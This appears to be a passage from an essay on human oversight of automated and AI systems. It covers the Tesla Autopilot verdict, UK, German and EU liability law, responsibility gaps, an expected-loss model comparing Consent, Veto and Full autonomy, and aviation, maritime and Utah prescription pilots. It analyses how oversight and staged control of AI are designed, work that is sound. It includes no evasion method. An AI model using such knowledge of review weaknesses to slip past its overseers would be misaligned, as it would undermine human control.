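In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In July 2026, Florida, Georgia and Alabama asked that court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The limit would reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending then, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot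 crash verdict*.

Tesla's supporters make two main arguments. The Washington Legal Foundation contends in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. If the court agrees, the 67/33 split can still stand. The trade association NetChoice, which joined a brief with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and others, argues that the jury judged a 2019 car by later standards. This second argument matters more for other manufacturers because it concerns whether the car was defective at all.

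The trial also depended on crash data that Tesla held. In October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for deliberate violations, after an independent researcher recovered data that, according to Electrek, Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. At the higher degrees, the manufacturer's logs may be the only evidence of what the machine detected and whether it warned anyone. A supervisor without access to them may be unable to show that they could not have responded in time.

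### How laws draw the line

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes whoever is driving at the time criminally responsible. A "user-in-charge" is someone in a position to control the car while an authorised self-driving feature drives it. This person commits no offence through the way the car drives itself, for example if it speeds. The immunity ends if the car issues a transition demand and the user does not take over in the time allowed. The user must also stay fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

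A company answers to the regulator for how each authorised car drives. The regulator can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation, and the company commits a crime if it withholds or falsifies important safety information. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so in December 2026 the immunity is more a planned change in British law than a protection drivers can rely on. Under a separate 2018 Act, when a listed automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

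Germany places more duties on the person in the driver's seat than Britain does. Under its Road Traffic Act, whoever switches on a highly or fully automated function still counts as the driver. The driver may look away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over without delay, both when the car issues a request and when obvious circumstances show that the function can no longer work properly. If a tyre starts to shred and the car does not detect it, a German driver who hears the banging and keeps watching a film has probably breached this duty. The British immunity, by contrast, depends on whether the car has issued a demand, and in this case it has not. German law keeps some Manual handling inside automated driving. This protects against faults that the car cannot detect, but it leaves drivers to work out afterwards what should have been obvious to them.

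German law requires a car with no driver to have a technical supervisor, who must assess the manoeuvres that the car proposes, switch off the driving function when the car signals a need for this, and contact the passengers after the car has put itself into a minimal risk condition. The supervisor does not have to watch constantly, and the car must reach that condition without help. The supervisor's duties therefore begin with a signal, which keeps them roughly within the supervisor's ability. The car's keeper, usually its owner, must maintain it and make sure that someone performs the supervisor's duties. The keeper must also compensate victims, up to a statutory limit, even if no one was careless.

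Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must let overseers understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties fall on companies. Article 14 does not make the overseer liable for a missed error or specify how to compensate a victim.

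An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment or critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital that buys an AI-controlled painkiller pump today can't yet rely on Article 14. Cars and aircraft mostly follow their own safety rules, and military systems fall outside the Act, so several of the machines discussed so far will not come under it even after those dates.

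The EU's new Product Liability Directive governs compensation for harm from products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to older products. Under the new directive, a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defective product even without proof that it was careless, and software now explicitly counts as a product. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that come from their updates or from their failure to supply a necessary safety update. If a company defies a court order to hand over relevant evidence, such as crash logs, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to disprove this.

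Florida divides compensation by fault, so Tesla owes only a third of the $129 million. Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when a third party, such as a careless driver, contributed to the harm. If a court found a similar car defective, two bystanders could claim their whole loss from the manufacturer, which could then try to recover part of it from the driver. They could not claim punitive damages like the $200 million in Florida under the directive, because it provides only for compensation.

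### Too much blame or too little

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human tends to take the blame. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that protects the people inside during a crash, but here the person protects the technical system and the organisation behind it. Her main cases are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the design that had shaped them.

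Tempe fits her description well, since prosecutors charged only the operator, who had little influence over the design. But both the operator and McGee had taken their eyes off the road, and a good account of responsibility has to consider that. The Florida jury did so when it assigned most of the fault to the driver but still held the manufacturer partly responsible. A few selected accidents can show how an operator comes to bear the blame, but not how often this happens.

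Andreas Matthias raised nearly the opposite worry in 2004, that there may be nobody to blame. He assumes that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires some ability to predict. A machine that keeps learning in use may come to follow rules that its makers did not write and its operators cannot foresee. Neither group then has enough control to be responsible for what the machine does. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap".

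One reply is that someone controlled the choice to put an unpredictable machine on the road. The owner of a dangerous dog cannot predict whom it will bite but can keep it on a lead. This reply closes the responsibility gap when the choice was reckless. It is less convincing when the company tested the machine thoroughly, everyone agreed that the remaining risk was reasonable, and the machine then did something nobody had imagined. The Tempe crash was not such a case, because engineers had designed the software to behave as it did.

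Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, repeat an existing distinction between four gaps in responsibility. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision to those it affected, nobody who answers to the public for it, or nobody who had taken on the duty of preventing the harm. The last is the easiest to address, because designers can look for missing duties before the machine is used. Mao and colleagues propose a table that links the system's behaviour and the human roles to possible gaps, and those gaps to requirements for oversight. In a user study, experts gave the resulting requirements higher average scores than those from an existing method on six of seven measures of quality. Most participants were students, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real industrial project.

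In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for keeping a system under "meaningful human control". The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires that its actions be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using it who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

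Uber's car failed the first condition. Any driver has a reason to brake for a person in the road, even outside a crosswalk, and the software did not respond to that reason. The second condition is harder to judge. The operator knew that she had to watch the road, and the engineers knew about the one-second delay, but NTSB's findings on risk assessment suggest that nobody at the company had properly considered what these two facts meant together.

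Neither condition requires anyone to act during the event, so more human involvement does not always mean more human control. A machine at Full autonomy can satisfy both conditions if its designers understood it and it responds to the right reasons, while a machine at Consent can fail both if the person clicking "approve" does not know what the command does. The second condition is weak because a company could meet it on paper by sending an employee on a course and naming that person as responsible. The authority and ability rule guards against this by requiring that the employee also have the power to change the design or take the machine out of service.

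Others think existing law is adequate. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued in 2017 that American product liability law, though imperfect, was probably compatible with automated driving. The Florida verdict gives this view some support, since the jury decided ordinary claims about defective design and inadequate warnings and found two parties responsible. Strict liability also reduces Matthias's problem for victims, because they need not show that anyone could have predicted what the machine did.

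This is a strong reply to the question of who pays, but the process is slow. More than seven years after the Key Largo crash, the parties were still arguing over the award. The reply also does not resolve the other senses of responsibility. The philosopher John Danaher has pointed out that people who suffer a wrong often want someone to deserve punishment, and a payment from a company that did nothing culpable does not give them that. Prosecutors who feel the same pressure will look for a person whose conduct fits an existing crime, and it is much easier to convict a supervisor filmed looking at a phone than a team that chose a one-second delay.

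## Choosing a degree for a particular hazard

A designer choosing a degree should start with the time available to mitigate the hazard, because it can rule out some degrees whatever their other merits. The designer should then establish how reliable the machine and the supervisor each are on this hazard, how much harm an unnecessary mitigation would do, and whether anyone could undo it. Finally, the designer has to check that the supervisor can stay as aware of the situation as the degree requires.

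### Time first

Suppose software at a chemical plant detects what looks like a leaking pipe and can close a valve to stop the flow. A real leak becomes dangerous after five minutes. The software needs half a minute to detect and assess it, and the operator in the control room needs up to two minutes to check the readings and answer. This leaves enough time for any degree at which the software reports the leak. If the leak became dangerous after one minute, only Override and Full autonomy would be fast enough. For Override, the operator would also have to be able to reopen the valve before a mistaken closure did serious harm.

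Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, apply a similar test to autonomous ships. The machine must be able to predict reliably that it will not need help for some time ahead. That time must be longer than the operator's *maximum* response time, because some responses will be slower than the average. They think an operator in a shore control centre would very likely need less than a minute, but they infer this partly from driving experiments. If a ship's crew goes to bed and nobody ashore is on watch, they suggest allowing 20 minutes. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each close 10 nautical miles in that time, so the machine would have to detect other ships reliably from at least that far away.

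They also show that the answer can change while the machine's task stays the same. An operator can leave a ship's autopilot alone if there is certainly nothing ahead, but has to watch it constantly among obstacles. The operator can leave it alone again if it is connected to a radar that gives a warning early enough. If the machine cannot determine how long it can cope, the designer has to assume that the operator may be needed immediately.

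### Reliability, cost and awareness

The designer has to measure the software's reliability on the specific hazard. Software that recognises large leaks may be poor at recognising small ones, and if leaks are rare, even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms. The designer also needs to know how often the operator answers in time and how often the answer is right.

The harm an unnecessary mitigation does depends largely on whether someone can reverse it. Closing a water pipe for ten minutes may do almost no harm, but closing a cooling pipe may ruin a batch or create a second hazard, and reopening the valve will not repair the damage. If only the last step is irreversible, the system can require the supervisor's approval for that step alone.

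The designer can then compare what the operator will know with the minimum the degree requires. An operator who meets that minimum when looking after one pipe may fall short with forty. If the operator falls short, the designer can reduce the workload, improve the display or choose a degree that depends less on the operator. If no degree works, the plant should not run the process under those conditions.

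### An illustrative comparison of losses

The numbers in this example are invented. The software's proposals to close the valve are right with probability $q = 0.9$. A leak that nobody stops causes a loss of $H = 100$, in any unit, and an unnecessary closure causes a loss of $C$. The operator answers in time with probability $r = 0.6$, and an answer is right with probability $c = 0.95$.

Under Consent, the valve closes on a real leak only if the operator answers in time and answers correctly. An unnecessary closure happens only if the operator answers and wrongly approves. Under Veto, a real leak continues only if the operator wrongly stops the closure, and an unnecessary closure goes ahead unless the operator correctly stops it. With no human check, the machine closes the valve every time, so the only loss comes from unnecessary closures. The expected losses per proposal are

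$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{consent}} &= q(1-rc)H + (1-q)r(1-c)C = 38.7 + 0.003\,C,\\
L_{\text{veto}} &= qr(1-c)H + (1-q)(1-rc)C = 2.7 + 0.043\,C,\\
L_{\text{autonomy}} &= (1-q)C = 0.1\,C.
\end{aligned}
$$

| Cost of an unnecessary closure | Consent | Veto | Full autonomy | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.7 | 3.1 | 1.0 | Full autonomy |
| 200 | 39.3 | 11.3 | 20.0 | Veto |
| 2,000 | 44.7 | 88.7 | 200.0 | Consent |

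Full autonomy is best while $C$ is below about 47, Veto from there to 900, and Consent above 900.

It may seem odd that these thresholds do not depend on $r$, the chance that the operator answers in time. Subtracting the losses explains it:

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{consent}} - L_{\text{veto}} &= (1-r)\,[\,qH - (1-q)C\,],\\
L_{\text{veto}} - L_{\text{autonomy}} &= r\,[\,q(1-c)H - (1-q)cC\,].
\end{aligned}
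$$

Consent and Veto lead to different results only when the operator doesn't answer. The better degree is then the one whose default is the better choice given only the machine's assessment. Veto and Full autonomy differ only when the operator answers. In both comparisons, $r$ determines how often the difference matters, but not which degree is better.

How often the operator answers in time affects whether the operator is worth having. At $C = 200$, Veto saves 8.7 per proposal compared with Full autonomy. If the operator answered only 10% of proposals in time, Veto would save 1.45, which might not justify keeping someone on watch.

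The machine's reliability, by contrast, changes both thresholds greatly. If half the proposals are right, Full autonomy is best only below about 5, and Consent is best above 100. If 99% are right, the thresholds are about 521 and 9,900. A designer with limited time for testing should therefore measure $q$ first.

The formulas also apply roughly to two other degrees. Override resembles Veto, with $r$ as the chance that the operator reverses a mistaken closure before it does harm. Advice resembles Consent with a lower $r$, because the operator must also close the valve in time.

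### What the comparison leaves out

The model starts with a proposal, so it leaves out leaks that the software never detects. If the software detects 95% of real leaks, the missed ones add an average loss of about 4.7 per proposal. At $C = 10$, that is nearly five times the loss calculated for Full autonomy. This added loss is the same for all three arrangements unless one makes the operator more likely to notice a leak unaided. Studying the readings before each approval might have that effect, which would favour Consent.

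A single value of $c$ also assumes that the operator judges right and wrong proposals equally well, but people tend to miss the machine's errors. Suppose the operator accepts 97% of right proposals and catches 14% of wrong ones, which is close to the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. Full autonomy is then best up to about 193 instead of 47, because the operator stops so few mistakes. The threshold of 900 stays the same, since it depends only on what happens when the operator is silent. Before removing the check, a designer should see whether a better display or fewer proposals would improve it.

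The values of $r$ and $c$ are also fixed in the model, although operators lose skill when they rarely practise. A value of $c$ measured in the first month may be too high a year later. The formula for Full autonomy does not include the operator's skill, so it leaves out the harm of losing that skill.

### Aviation, shipping and critical infrastructure

Regulators rarely calculate expected losses in this way. The aviation regulator EASA classifies AI by its relationship with the user, and describes four levels in a paper for a September 2026 conference (EASA, 2026). Level 0 AI gathers and analyses information without interacting with the user or affecting decisions. Level 1 AI supports a person's analysis or decisions, so this level covers Warning and Advice. Level 2 AI decides or acts automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 AI operates with little or no human intervention in real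 time.

Level 2 could describe Consent, Veto or Override, so an airline cannot tell from the level alone what happens if the pilot stays silent. EASA's other questions are more useful for choosing a degree. EASA asks applicants whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, and warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The evidence it asks for also depends on how far people rely on the AI. A tool may need no separate qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but a tool whose output is not verified in a safety-related activity needs qualification that matches the risk. A reviewer who approves nearly everything out of habit should not count as independent verification.

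Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent, is the least settled. EASA (2024) published guidance on Levels 1 and 2, and EASA (2026) released a draft in June that extends it to Level 3. The consultation closed in August. The rules EASA proposed in November 2025 cover only Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, used four degrees of autonomy when it began reviewing its rules in 2018. Its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) has no numbered levels. Each ship's certificate comes with a record that lists, for every phase of a voyage and every function, who or what performs the function, who supervises it and from where. This record resembles the grid of hazards and functions, but its rows are jobs such as navigation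 instead of hazards.

Some of the code's provisions in effect set a degree. The system that monitors a ship's stability should suggest a change of speed or course in dangerous waves, which is Advice. An autonomous navigation system may not use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval, which is Consent. If a security incident cuts the radio link, the ship should enter a fallback state by itself. This requires Full autonomy because nobody ashore can reach the ship.

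IMO also wants crew and remote operators to be able to take over autonomous functions at all times, with "ample time" to understand the situation first, but it does not specify how long that is. An inspector could check for ample time by using Rødseth and Wennersberg's comparison of look-ahead time with maximum response time.

They go further and argue that autonomy has no levels, because under given conditions an operator either can leave the machine alone or cannot. This is a good test of whether someone must be watching, but it hides a difference that matters for hazards, since they count an operator who can only veto the machine's action as still in control, although the machine will act if that operator is asleep. They also doubt that fully autonomous ships make sense, partly because every ship will need a captain somewhere. A ship with a captain can still have Full autonomy for a single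 hazard, such as a lost link.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose four modes of oversight for critical infrastructure such as power and water. They would fully automate tasks that take milliseconds, such as balancing loads on a power grid, and build in safeguards. In steady operation, a person would supervise the AI and be able to interrupt it. Restoring service after a failure would require human approval, because an error could do widespread harm. In a crisis, people would set the goals and limits within which the AI works.

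| | EASA | IMO | Sharma and Pursiainen |
|---|---|---|---|
| What receives a class | an AI-based system | each function in each phase of a voyage | a task |
| Classes | Levels 0 to 3 | no levels | four modes |
| Separates approval from mere supervision | not by level | for some functions | yes |
| Status | guidance, with rules proposed for Levels 1 and 2 | voluntary since July 2026 | academic proposal |

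Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish approval from supervision most clearly, though their supervised mode still combines Veto and Override. They argue for human command in a crisis because AI does badly in situations unlike its training data. In the loss model's terms, nobody knows $q$ for an event that has never happened. But they acknowledge that stress and information overload also impair human judgement in a crisis, and they propose extensive simulator training to address this. They have not tested the four modes, whereas IMO plans to learn from the voluntary code before making it binding. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives 1 January 2032 as the date a mandatory version should take effect.

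### Releasing authority in stages

If nobody knows $q$ at the start, a designer can begin with Consent and give the machine more authority as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. The pilot lasts one year and covers only topical treatments, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. Prescribing a cream is not run-time hazard mitigation in the strict sense, but the physician's role changes in the same way as a supervisor's. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of review:

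| Patients | What a physician does | Closest degree |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | approves every prescription | Consent |
| Up to the 500th | reviews prescriptions after the AI has issued them | Override, if the review comes early enough to prevent harm |
| After that | checks a weekly sample | Full autonomy for every prescription outside the sample |

Limiting the pilot to topical treatments keeps $C$ low, because a patient can usually stop using a cream that irritates the skin. The patient counts are harder to justify on their own. If physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence, assuming that they catch every error and that later patients resemble the first ones. If they catch only half the errors, the limit rises to about 6%.

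An error rate below 3% would justify the first step in most cases. By the formula for Consent and Veto, letting prescriptions go out without approval is better unless a wrong prescription is more than about 33 times as bad as a withheld one. But the people running the pilot would first need to measure how good its reviewers are. They could insert some deliberately wrong prescriptions, or have physicians decide on some patients before seeing the AI's choice.

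After 500 patients without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6%. If a reviewer is right 95% of the time, checking every prescription then reduces the expected loss only if giving a wrong one is more than about nine times as bad as withholding a good one. The second step also needs evidence about timing, because late review protects patients only if it finds errors before they do harm. Rare harm could still go unnoticed, since a reaction that affects one patient in a thousand has a 61% chance of not occurring among the first 500.

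Weekly samples can reveal a decline in quality, but slowly. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong and a physician checks 20 a week, each weekly sample has an 18% chance of including an error, so finding the first one would take five or six weeks on average. The sample therefore has to be larger when more patients could be harmed in that time.

In Utah's earlier pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, but sources differ on whether the initial physician review is counted across all patients or within each drug class. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article from the law firm Dinsmore, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then a random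 sample of about 10%. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs would give fewer than two cases per drug on average, so an AI could pass that test while regularly making mistakes with one drug.

The Utah Department of Commerce describes its agreements with AI companies as temporary relief from regulation to gather evidence, and stresses that they are not endorsements. The evidence matters only if it can lead to stopping or reversing the transfer of authority to the machine. A pilot could set a maximum error rate for each step in advance and return to human approval of every action if the rate in a sample exceeds that limit, much as Claude Code returns to manual approval after its actions are blocked repeatedly.

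IMO's code also allows approval in stages. Once its individual systems have passed their tests, a ship can start operating on a provisional certificate limited to a set period and area. During these trials it should have extra protection, such as a mode of operation different from the one planned for the finished ship. If a control centre is approved to run one ship and its owner later adds a second, the authorities may need to reconsider the assumptions behind the first approval, because the same operators must now divide their attention.
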